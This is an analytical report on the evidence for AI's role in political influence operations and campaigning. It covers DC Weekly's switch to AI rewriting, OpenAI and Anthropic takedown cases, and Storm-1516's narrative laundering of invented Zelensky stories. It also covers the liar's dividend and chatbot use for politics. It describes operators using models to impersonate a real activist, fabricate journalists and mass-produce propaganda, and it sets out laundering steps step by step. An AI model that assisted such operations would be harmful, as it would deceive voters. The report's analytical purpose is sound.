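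CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported just before the midterm elections that a growing number of campaigns were using AI systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used such a system despite being personally "pretty against AI". Campaigns evidently find the tools affordable, but adoption alone doesn't show that they win votes.

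Reply rates may also fall as more campaigns do this. One voter in Ohio told NPR that political texts, sometimes five a day, made her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democratic campaigns with technology, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and doubted that AI could make it effective again when people already hate it.

### Does it matter that people dislike the idea?

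Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about being contacted by a campaign on an issue they considered important. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would come from a person or a chatbot and whether it would inform or try to persuade, and they measured six reactions.

People judged contact by AI more harshly on five of the six measures in both countries. They found it less acceptable, saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, and expected less good to come of it. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns, and thought less of the organisation responsible. The exception was willingness to take part, the measure that bears most directly on reach. An openly persuasive purpose produced the same five penalties,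 and in Britain it also made people less willing to take part.

The participants were reacting to a description, and people may behave differently when a message arrives on their phone. The description also told them they would be dealing with AI. Campaigns in California and North Dakota have to disclose this in their first message, but a covert operator could have the chatbot claim to be human. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human than when it identified itself as AI, either immediately or five weeks later. Since participants had already agreed to take part, the experiment can't show whether the lie would make more people start a conversation.

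An operator can avoid the cost of recruitment by posting where people already argue. In a test that became public in April 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly credit those who change their minds. A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned this credit three to six times as often as comments by ordinary users. The forum's moderators objected that members had not consented and that some accounts had invented identities, including that of a rape victim. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

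The test suggests that AI can persuade people who are not taking part in a survey, at almost no cost per person reached. But members of this forum ask strangers to change their minds, which few voters do. Members also give the credit publicly and soon after reading a comment, so it does not show how long a change of mind lasts.

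## What have influence operations that use AI achieved so far?

Governments and companies that sell influence to clients have used language models in influence operations since at least 2023. There is good evidence on how much material these operations published, but much less on how many people saw it. Almost nobody has measured whether it changed people's minds.

### A Russian site before and after AI

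The clearest evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after 20 September 2023, when its operators began using an OpenAI model. The data covered 22,889 articles from April to November. The date is fairly certain because the site's text stopped matching other websites word for word, and one article that day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

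Before the switch, the operators mostly copied articles from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site. Afterwards, they took most of their stories from Fox News and Russian state media and had the model rewrite them with a political slant. They also had it score articles for importance, presumably to help them choose what to publish.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. They can't rule out that something else at the operation changed at the same time.

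The site also drew on a wider range of sources and ran more articles about guns, crime and international news, and fewer about American domestic affairs. The increase in articles about guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. A statistical measure of topic variety within a typical article rose from 0.29 to 0.45, though this is not quite the same as variety across the whole site. The operators may have wanted this mix, or it may have been a side effect of the new method.

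The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods and were no less willing to share the AI-assisted articles. A test of 20 articles on one subject could miss a modest difference, but the results match the earlier experiment, in which GPT-3's propaganda was about as persuasive as the original.

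AI therefore raised the site's output without much changing its effect per reader. The operation would have persuaded about 2.4 times as many people if every new article had attracted as many readers as the old ones, but hardly any more if the same readers had just had more articles to choose from. The study did not measure the site's audience, so we can't tell which is closer to what happened.

Most of the articles were probably filler to make the site look like a newspaper. The operators placed more than a dozen invented stories among them, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated the invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Readers in the survey trusted the site just as much before the switch to AI, so the survey provides no sign that AI helped by making the site look more genuine.

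### What AI companies have found

AI companies can see what an operator asks their models to do. To describe the impact of the resulting material, OpenAI and Anthropic use the six-category Breakout Scale. Material in Category One stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms, but there is no evidence that real people picked it up. The higher categories require wider distribution and, toward the top of the scale, broad public attention or an effect on policy.

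OpenAI's early cases were near the bottom of the scale. In its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI said AI had helped operators write more with fewer mistakes but had not won them large audiences. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said the operators had not solved "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024). That August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* described an operation that produced articles for five fake news sites and short social media comments about American politics, and placed it at the low end of Category Two.

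Later cases were mostly similar. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) covers another likely Iranian operation, whose accounts posed on X as residents of the countries they targeted. Their posts typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign from China about American data centres. The operators used ChatGPT to produce posts and edited images and to automate routine work. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

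In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a fake research institute, whose website contained copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute. OpenAI judged the operation's audiences relatively small. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center put the operation at the low end of Category Three.

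Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows what each operation used Claude for and what Anthropic could establish about its audience.

| Operation | Main uses of AI | Evidence of an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts and appraisals | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
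| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | One matched post had about 2,000 views; at least one item went on air | None given |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, personas and multilingual content | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards shared it | 3 |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Fake influencers, reports and UN testimony | Activity on several platforms | 3 |
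| Supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | Invented news for online videos | Matching videos on several channels, with no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | Voter targeting, fake accounts and a fake news site | Only the operator's own figures | 2 |
| Iranian opposition group in exile | Impersonation, fake spokespeople and posts | Distribution through the group's own media | 2 |
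| Kenyan political marketer | Batches of 50 posts | None beyond its own network | 1 |

An operation's category in the table is a poor guide to how many people it reached. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. The French agency, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, is in Category Two.

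Some of these cases suggest that AI lets more people run influence operations. One person in rural Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The French and Turkish companies sold influence alongside ordinary commercial work, or disguised it as such work. The French agency's sites took opposing political positions for different audiences, which suggests it worked for whoever paid.

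Only the Iranian opposition case clearly involved persuasion through conversation. The operators had Claude imitate a real activist's writing, based on about 8,400 of his posts, and discuss politics with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. This resembles the persuasion experiments more closely than a fake news article does, although those experiments did not test the advantage of posing as someone the target knows. But Anthropic did not report whether any of the contacts changed their views, and the known audience was small. In one instance, the operators sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once.

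### Why more content has not meant more readers

Researchers outside the AI companies have reached similar conclusions by studying what operations post. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, November 2025) reviewed nine operations for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. It found that AI had made the operations faster and larger, but that the material was often crude, with stiff video presenters, poor grammar and sometimes a model's instructions left in the text. Judging by public engagement figures, few real users responded.

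CopyCop, a Russian operation, rewrote articles with language models and set up more than 200 websites in 2025. A network probably based in China used AI to summarise and translate articles from Chinese state television across 11 websites and 16 social media accounts, but some of its images carried the broadcaster's logo. Operation Overload used AI-generated voices in videos impersonating European officials, but its material rarely spread outside its own circle.

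The crudeness of the material is surprising, because models can write propaganda as well as people can. The operators may have cared more about volume than quality, or may not have checked the results. Better models would make careless work look more presentable but wouldn't fix either problem.

Engagement is also an imperfect guide to reach. A pro-China network called Shadow Play accumulated 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers on YouTube with videos that used AI voiceovers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount this because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. The views could be fake too, but people also watch videos without commenting. Their judgement of CopyCop has a similar problem, because its posts received minimal engagement, yet the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference judged that the operation had achieved very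 high visibility. Both can be true, since other people can spread an operation's stories even when its own posts get little engagement.

### Reaching people through real media

Operations have done better when they used somebody else's audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described an Iranian operation and a Russian one. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6, and this was the first time it had reported campaigns it considered high-impact.

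The Iranian operation invented seven journalists, each supposedly from a Western country, and offered their articles to news outlets. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The stories were not necessarily all false. The operation also generated social media comments about the war between the United States and Iran.

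That is roughly as many articles in 15 months as DC Weekly published on an average day in 2023. But the Iranian articles appeared in outlets that already had readers. The number of placements does not measure how many people read the articles, and some placements were syndicated copies.

The Russian operation ran a think tank in Latin America that tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence local politics. Its local employees apparently did not know they worked for a Russian group, and they seem to have written most of its original content. The people running the accounts that OpenAI banned mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). AI therefore seems to have contributed much less to this operation's messages than to those of the failed content farms.

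In those internal reports, operators claimed that news outlets had picked up false stories and that one story had prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament. They had reason to exaggerate to their bosses. When OpenAI investigated the claims, it found that campaigns to place stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those using fake accounts. It also said that AI had given operators greater scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability, according to The Jerusalem Post. Fluent English may have helped an Iranian writer get past an editor, but OpenAI's findings don't show how many articles the same people could have placed without AI.

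Anthropic found the same pattern in its cases, where state broadcasters gave operators their largest genuine audiences. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created in 2017. The station had built its audience long before it used a language model. If its staff would otherwise have filled the same airtime without AI, then AI saved labour but added little reach.

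A Chinese case that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 also suggests that some operators can manage without a particular model. According to CyberScoop, ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but weeks later the same user made requests that indicated the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and access to Chinese AI models, so ChatGPT may have added little.

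### Has AI changed an election?

Before 2024, when a record number of countries held elections, many researchers and companies warned that AI could flood campaigns with convincing falsehoods. By December, Meta had concluded that any impact was "modest and limited in scope". Anthropic said that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the American vote. Each company examined only its own services, so these findings are weak evidence about what voters saw elsewhere. They also partly reflect the companies' restrictions. Meta's image generator, for example, rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of American politicians.

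Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the warnings had overestimated AI's role. People already have far more political content than they can read, so producing more does not attract more readers. Most people rely on sources they know, and fabricators could already deceive people cheaply before AI existed. Personalised messages need good data about voters and seem to add little, and voters are hard to persuade in any case. Simon and Altay also worried that alarm about AI would distract from older problems, such as politicians who mislead the public.

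The argument fits the record of fake news sites and automated posts well. It is less certain to hold for conversational AI, which has larger measured effects, although operators would still need to find people willing to talk to it.

People most often cite Romania against this view. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single digits for most of the campaign, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, after the government released intelligence documents about a TikTok campaign promoting him. The court's grounds included undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

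But the released documents mainly described coordinated accounts, paid influencers and favourable treatment by TikTok's recommendation system. None of these methods requires generative AI, and the public evidence does not show that AI-generated material was decisive. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for part of the influencer campaign that ended up helping him. There is no sound estimate of how many votes the TikTok activity changed, or of how many changed because of AI.

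The case still matters because Georgescu's sudden rise suggests that a campaign on a platform that recommends videos from strangers might reach far more people than Russian posts on Twitter did in 2016. If so, it is evidence that distribution is important, and AI could contribute by making more videos.

AI's role is easier to document in Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce Russian-language articles and to spread false, defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu. This material appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated it so that it looked independently confirmed. A separate Russian operation, Undercut, spread AI-generated cartoons and altered videos accusing Sandu and her party of corruption. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw no sign that these drew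 much attention. Sandu's party won the election, so the operations did not decide who governed, but they may have affected its share of the vote.

In the American midterms of November 2026, the best-documented use of AI was by the campaigns themselves, including the text-message services described earlier. Foreign operations also targeted Americans that year, including the Chinese campaign about data centres and the French agency's fake news sites, which had other audiences too. But none of Anthropic's nine cases was mainly about the midterms, and the company's account ends in August, before the final weeks of campaigning.

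No one seems to have estimated AI's effect on the midterm results yet. An estimate now would be early, since the main study of Russian Twitter posts in the 2016 election did not appear until 2023. Researchers would also need to know which voters encountered AI-made material or talked to a campaign's chatbot.

### The operations nobody caught

All these cases come from operations that someone detected, and careless operators are easier to detect. Wack and colleagues could date DC Weekly's switch to AI partly because its operators published the model's notes along with the articles. A site whose staff deleted those notes might have escaped attention. An operator who runs an open model on private computers leaves no record with an AI company. The known cases may therefore make AI-assisted operations look cruder and less effective than they are.

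Early detection also keeps audiences small. Anthropic often finds operations while they are still preparing material, and it stopped several before they could build a following. Their low reach therefore doesn't show what they would have achieved if left alone.

Other biases could make AI-assisted operations look more successful than they are. Anthropic says that it selected its most notable and novel cases, so a typical operation may achieve even less. Failed operations that nobody noticed are also missing. One discovery can also lead to another. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer, and outside investigators led it to the operation in the Central African Republic. Because the published cases are not a random sample, the share that reached an audience can't be read as a success rate for AI-assisted operations in general.

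The companies also cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves their services. Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies' data, where it usually finds views, shares or reposts. For instance, it could not confirm that the UN testimony written for the Emirati operation reached its intended audience, although its overview of the nine cases describes such testimony as delivered in a live session.

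None of the disclosures described here includes a survey comparing people who saw an operation's material with similar people who did not. Wack and colleagues measured agreement with real propaganda, but their participants were paid to read it.

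## Can an operation succeed without changing many minds?

The studies that found no change in attitudes or votes compared people who had an operation's posts in their feeds with people who did not. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) argue in *State-sponsored agenda setting* that this comparison could miss much of an operation's effect.

A false story can reach people who never see the original post, since a friend or commentator may repeat it in their own words. A study of direct exposure would count these people as unexposed. Suppose a story lowers support for foreign aid by 3 percentage points among everyone who hears it. If 90% of those who saw the original posts hear the story, and so do 80% of everyone else, support falls by 2.7 points in the first group and 2.4 in the second. The study would find a difference of 0.3 points and miss most of the effect. This is a reason to doubt that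 the null results rule out a larger effect, but it is not evidence that the Russian posts of 2016 had a large indirect effect.

The other reason is that an operation may not need to change anyone's opinion. Agenda setting means changing which subjects people attend to and discuss. It can also change which aspect of a subject they discuss, such as corruption in Ukraine instead of the country's defence. Warren and colleagues cite research on Twitter which found that legislators tend to follow the issues the public is discussing, and respond most to their own supporters. If supporters' posts about Ukrainian corruption fill a legislator's feed, the legislator may conclude that voters want to cut aid, even if no voter has changed their mind.

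### How to launder a story

Warren and colleagues tested this idea on a Russian campaign that Microsoft calls Storm-1516, which has spread invented stories since 2023. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) links it to Russian military intelligence and to former employees of Prigozhin's troll factory. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also connects it with John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia.

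The campaign relies on narrative laundering, which means passing a planted story through increasingly credible outlets or people until its origin is hidden. Researchers divide the process into placement, layering and integration, by analogy with money laundering. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) traces one story through all three stages. According to the story, Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York while her husband was in the city to speak at the United Nations.

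Placement is the story's first appearance. On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account with no other videos posted a clip of a woman who said she had interned at Cartier. She claimed that Zelenska had got her fired, and briefly showed a receipt.

Layering moves the story to sources that look more trustworthy. On 2 October, a news site in Burkina Faso reported the woman's claim, and at least four other African sites followed within hours. One of them, Nigeria's *The Nation*, listed the article as sponsored content, but readers who came from social media would not have seen that label. More than three dozen Russian outlets then cited *The Nation*. Meanwhile, an apparently fake account on X posted the story in replies to right-leaning influencers. One influencer wrote about it the next day and got nearly 750,000 views.

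In the last stage, called integration, real people and more credible sources pass the story on. Users shared the Cartier story more than 20,000 times in English on X alone. On 7 October, the Italian news site Open showed that the woman was a student and salon manager in St. Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.

### Eleven stories about the Zelenskys

Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 stories claiming that President Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife had bought a luxury such as a Bugatti, a yacht or a French vineyard. The stories implied that the couple had spent Western aid on themselves. Warren and colleagues compared the four weeks before each story's release with the week of release and the four weeks after that.

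They first measured the share of posts on X about the couple that contained words specific to the story, such as "Bugatti". They also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, label a random sample of 40,000 posts about the couple by whether each post accused the Zelenskys of any kind of corruption. This was meant to show whether the stories increased talk of corruption or just replaced older accusations. Finally, they compared Google searches about each story with all searches about Zelensky.

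The table shows the average share before release and the change from that level, in percentage points.

| Measure | Before release | Release week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about the story | 0.0% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Posts alleging corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Searches about the story | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

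Posts alleging corruption rose from 10.2% to 17.0% of the total, then fell back within a week. Searches stayed detectably higher for two more weeks. X users posted about the couple roughly 75,000 times a day on average, so 7.6% of a typical week's posts is about 40,000.

Because each effect was so short, the average effect over the whole period was much smaller. Warren and colleagues calculate that the 11 stories raised the share of posts alleging corruption by about 10%, or about one percentage point, over 78 weeks. They add that Storm-1516 released at least 65 stories in that time, nearly one a week. If all of them did as well, they say, the campaign continuously influenced 7–10% of the discussion of its chosen topics. That estimate seems too high, because only 21 of the stories were about the Zelenskys and 28 were not about Ukraine at all, so most topics would have gone weeks without a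 new story.

### Did the stories cause the increase?

There is strong evidence that the campaign increased posts about the stories themselves. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and a Bugatti together before the campaign did, and the words tied to each story became more common after its release in all 11 cases. The measure counts posts that mocked or debunked a story, but it misses posts that described the story in other words.

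It is harder to be sure that the stories caused the rise in corruption allegations, because people were already making them. The estimate assumes that no other news increased such talk in the same weeks. With only 11 events, a few coincidences could matter, although a statistical test suited to small samples also found that the release-week increase was unlikely to be due to chance. That test cannot rule out that the operators deliberately released stories when Western aid was already in the news, as they did with the Cartier story. After the releases in January and April 2024, allegations of corruption rose much more than posts containing the stories' keywords. The stories may have started a wider discussion, or something else in those weeks may have caused the rise.

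Still, the stories probably caused most of the increase in allegations. The increase was about as large as we would expect from the number of posts about the stories, and it ended when those posts became rare. Other news could explain it only if that news had repeatedly followed the same pattern.

The language model's errors add some uncertainty about the size of the increase. On 299 posts that two people also labelled, the model found only 58% of those that alleged corruption, and 87% of the posts it flagged did allege it. At those rates, the true share of posts alleging corruption over the whole period would be about 15%, rather than the 10% the model flagged. The errors would exaggerate the increase if the model recognised the new stories more reliably than other accusations. That is plausible, since a post about a yacht bought with aid money takes less context to understand than a sarcastic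 remark.

The campaign also paid for some of the posts. According to VIGINUM's analysis of 77 stories, which Warren and colleagues cite, Storm-1516 relied mainly on paid influencers to spread its material. Warren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the fifth of users who had the fewest followers, to remove likely bots, and found effects at least as large. But this would not remove influencers with big audiences. Paid posts are very unlikely to make up most of the 40,000 posts a week, though a few large accounts could supply many of the views. The searches are better evidence that ordinary people noticed the stories, but some people may have searched to check a claim they doubted.

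### Did the attention change anything?

Warren and colleagues did not measure whether anyone believed the stories. Linvill and Warren found that the Cartier story spread mainly among people already inclined to accept it, so a large change of opinion is unlikely. An operation aimed at influencing legislators has less need to change opinions, since a politician may respond when supporters talk more about a view they already held.

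The study did not measure effects on policy either. Warren and colleagues note that support for Ukraine has fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats, and that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story in a post against funding Ukraine. We can't tell from either fact what would have happened without the campaign.

Politicians may also have helped to create the story. Belogolova, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat*, point out that in July 2023, months before the Russian story appeared, J. D. Vance, then a senator, complained about sending "another yacht" to Zelensky. They argue that the operators took a rumour from the American right and presented it as reported fact. The Russian version added details, such as a $75 million price for two yachts, and gave Greene an article to link to.

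Aid totals also leave the question open. American aid to Ukraine fell by 99% in 2025, according to figures from the Kiel Institute, a German think tank, reported by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news. But the drop came after Donald Trump returned to office. European military aid rose to 67% above its 2022–2024 average in the same period, even though Storm-1516 was targeting Europe too.

### What AI could contribute to such a campaign

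Warren and colleagues did not compare stories made with AI to stories made without it, so their results measure the effect of the campaign, not how much AI added. The campaign's technique is much older. The KGB launched its AIDS story in 1983 by planting a letter in an Indian newspaper it had set up, and later cited the letter as a source.

AI seems to have done only background work in the Cartier case. The woman in the video was real, and people with existing audiences spread the story. DC Weekly, the fake American news site, published it on 3 October among its AI-rewritten articles. But Russian outlets and Russia's embassy in London cited *The Nation*, and a contributor to RT linked to another Nigerian site. The story would probably have spread about as far without DC Weekly.

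The campaign has since used AI in more ways. AFP's *France says dozens of disinformation attacks came from Russia* (2025) reports that the campaign used AI to create realistic profiles. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* puts one set of stories at 55 million views, though views don't show whether people believed them. In October 2026, the campaign posted two fake videos attacking a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Linvill told NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces.

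Face swapping solves a problem the operators had in 2023, when Open identified the supposed Cartier intern, but it may do little to help a story spread. Fact-checkers debunked nearly all of the 11 stories about the Zelenskys, often quickly, yet only 0.3% of the sampled posts were fact-checks. A debunking that few people see doesn't limit a story's audience much, so an operator gains little by preventing it.

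AI can also produce material that makes a false source look real. In another case, operators stole a journalist's name and photo for an article linking the French president, Emmanuel Macron, to Jeffrey Epstein. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that they had also set up 91 earlier fake articles under that name, which a model could write in minutes. The invented journalists in the Iranian operation described earlier needed a similar record of past work.

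AI cannot easily replace an influencer's following. The October videos first appeared on an account with few followers, and 15 suspected bots shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. That video had about 857,000 views within a day of its release. NPR did not report how many of those views came from the large accounts, but buying access to an audience is the tactic the campaign has used most consistently.

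That access may be cheap. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report about a pro-Trump influencer who said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. If that price is typical, making a video with actors may cost more than getting someone to post it. An operator who used AI to save money on production could buy many more posts, so AI would add more reach than it does for an operation that spends most of its money on advertising. One influencer's claim is weak evidence for this, and an influencer who keeps posting invented stories risks losing followers or the account itself.

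### Can warnings about propaganda help the propagandist?

An operation might also do harm by making people suspect that manipulation is everywhere. Belogolova and colleagues argue that officials and researchers add to this suspicion when they exaggerate what foreign operations achieve. Telling voters that Russian propaganda has "infected" a political party suggests that foreigners control its politicians and that its supporters cannot think for themselves. It also lets leaders blame foreigners for divisions that began at home.

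Publicity can help the original story too. Greene's link went to the Strategic Culture Foundation, which had kept publishing false stories after the US government sanctioned it as a front for Russian intelligence. Belogolova and colleagues suspect that the operators expect to be exposed and design their campaigns to benefit from it. Gavin Wilde, who co-wrote the essay, argues in *From Panic to Policy* (2024) that media is only one route to foreign subversion, and that such subversion's success seems to depend partly on existing political conditions. Research and policy that concentrate on online manipulation may therefore be misplaced.

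The Soviet AIDS story shows how an operation can get too much credit. Linvill and Warren cite a 2006 study in which as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS came from a US government laboratory. But according to Belogolova and colleagues, activists in the United States invented the story and the communist intelligence services only amplified it. The study therefore doesn't show how many people believed it because of the KGB.

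Some descriptions of Storm-1516 also go further than the evidence. The European Policy Centre's *Storm-1516* (2025) calls it part of a "sustained cognitive attack" designed to "hijack reality". The increases that Warren and colleagues measured lasted a week or two for posts and about three weeks for searches.

Belogolova and colleagues plausibly argue that such language damages trust, but they support this with examples rather than a test of how warnings affect people. They also accept that playing down the threat could leave the public unprepared. They advise publishing the evidence behind a claim and considering beforehand whether exposing a story will spread it further.

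### Suspicion of AI and confidence in elections

American adults who said they had more often seen campaign material they suspected was AI-generated had less confidence in the results of the 2024 presidential election. *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Labarre and Christoffersen, 2026) reports this pattern both in a survey of 1,003 adults during the election and in a survey of 1,059 after it.

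This does not show that AI-made material reduced their confidence. People who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that what they see is fake, and general distrust of institutions could cause both the suspicion and the low confidence. Each survey questioned people only once, so the researchers could not tell which came first. Suspicion is also a poor measure of exposure, since readers rarely recognise AI-written text. The link appeared both during and after the election, but only an experiment that randomly varied exposure or warnings could show whether either one lowers confidence.

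### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Politicians can exploit this suspicion by claiming that genuine evidence against them is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". For example, the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory comments as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

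Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic in five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022 (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Participants read or watched a real report of a politician saying something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the report fake. One version said it was hard to know what was true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

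When the politician was responding to a written report, the first reply raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the second raised it by 0.21. In one experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. Neither reply detectably reduced trust in the media compared with silence.

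However, measuring what the claim of fakery adds requires comparing it with an ordinary denial. Schiff and colleagues did this in one experiment, where calling the report fake raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more than simply denying it, a difference that chance could explain. Politicians may therefore gain little more by exploiting public worry about fakes than by lying in the usual way. This worry might also make ordinary denials more believable, but the experiment could not test that.

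Calling a real video a deepfake, meaning one that AI has generated or altered, mostly failed to raise support. The exception was in November 2022, when a reply that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The same reply had not worked in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, but the later one also used a different survey company and took place just after the midterm elections. AI-generated video has since become far more convincing, so people may now be more willing to doubt a real recording.

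## What changes when people bring their political questions to a chatbot?

An influence operation usually has to interrupt people by putting posts in their feeds or texting them uninvited, and most of them ignore it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, and may return the next day with another question. An operator who could influence the chatbot's answers would not have to pay for advertising, which made up almost all the cost of a conversation in the estimates above.

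A chatbot could influence its users' political views in three ways. The model's owner, or a government with power over the owner, could tilt its answers. Outsiders could plant false stories in the sources it uses. The model could also influence users without anyone intending it.

### How many people ask about politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, but far fewer use them for politics. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, 8% said they were using a chatbot for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). They mainly wanted information about candidates or help checking facts. Eight per cent is about 21 million people, and it is roughly nine times the share of Meta's users whom Chen and colleagues drew into a conversation by offering a dollar.

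Few Americans rely on chatbots for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from them at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Only 3% did so often, and 65% never did.

More people see AI answers without looking for them, because search engines now place AI summaries beside ordinary results. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. The figure covers searches on every subject, so it does not show how many people have read a summary about politics.

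Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in Britain just after the July 2024 election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They estimate that 13% had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. Only 9% named chatbots when asked where they had found out about these subjects. Use has probably grown since. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 British adults in which Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen found that people increasingly use AI for political information.

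Most political questions are plain requests for facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler of New York University classed between 5% and 18% of queries in collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations as political. People asked for facts such as the election date much more often than they asked whom to vote for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a substantial share of political use is practical work with documents and institutions. A request for a date or a translation gives a model little opportunity to persuade, so the effects of nine-minute debates in experiments do not apply directly to these exchanges.

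### What if the owner tilts the model?

The persuasion experiments described earlier used models that were told to argue for a position. A chatbot's owner could promote a position less openly by slanting its answers to ordinary questions.

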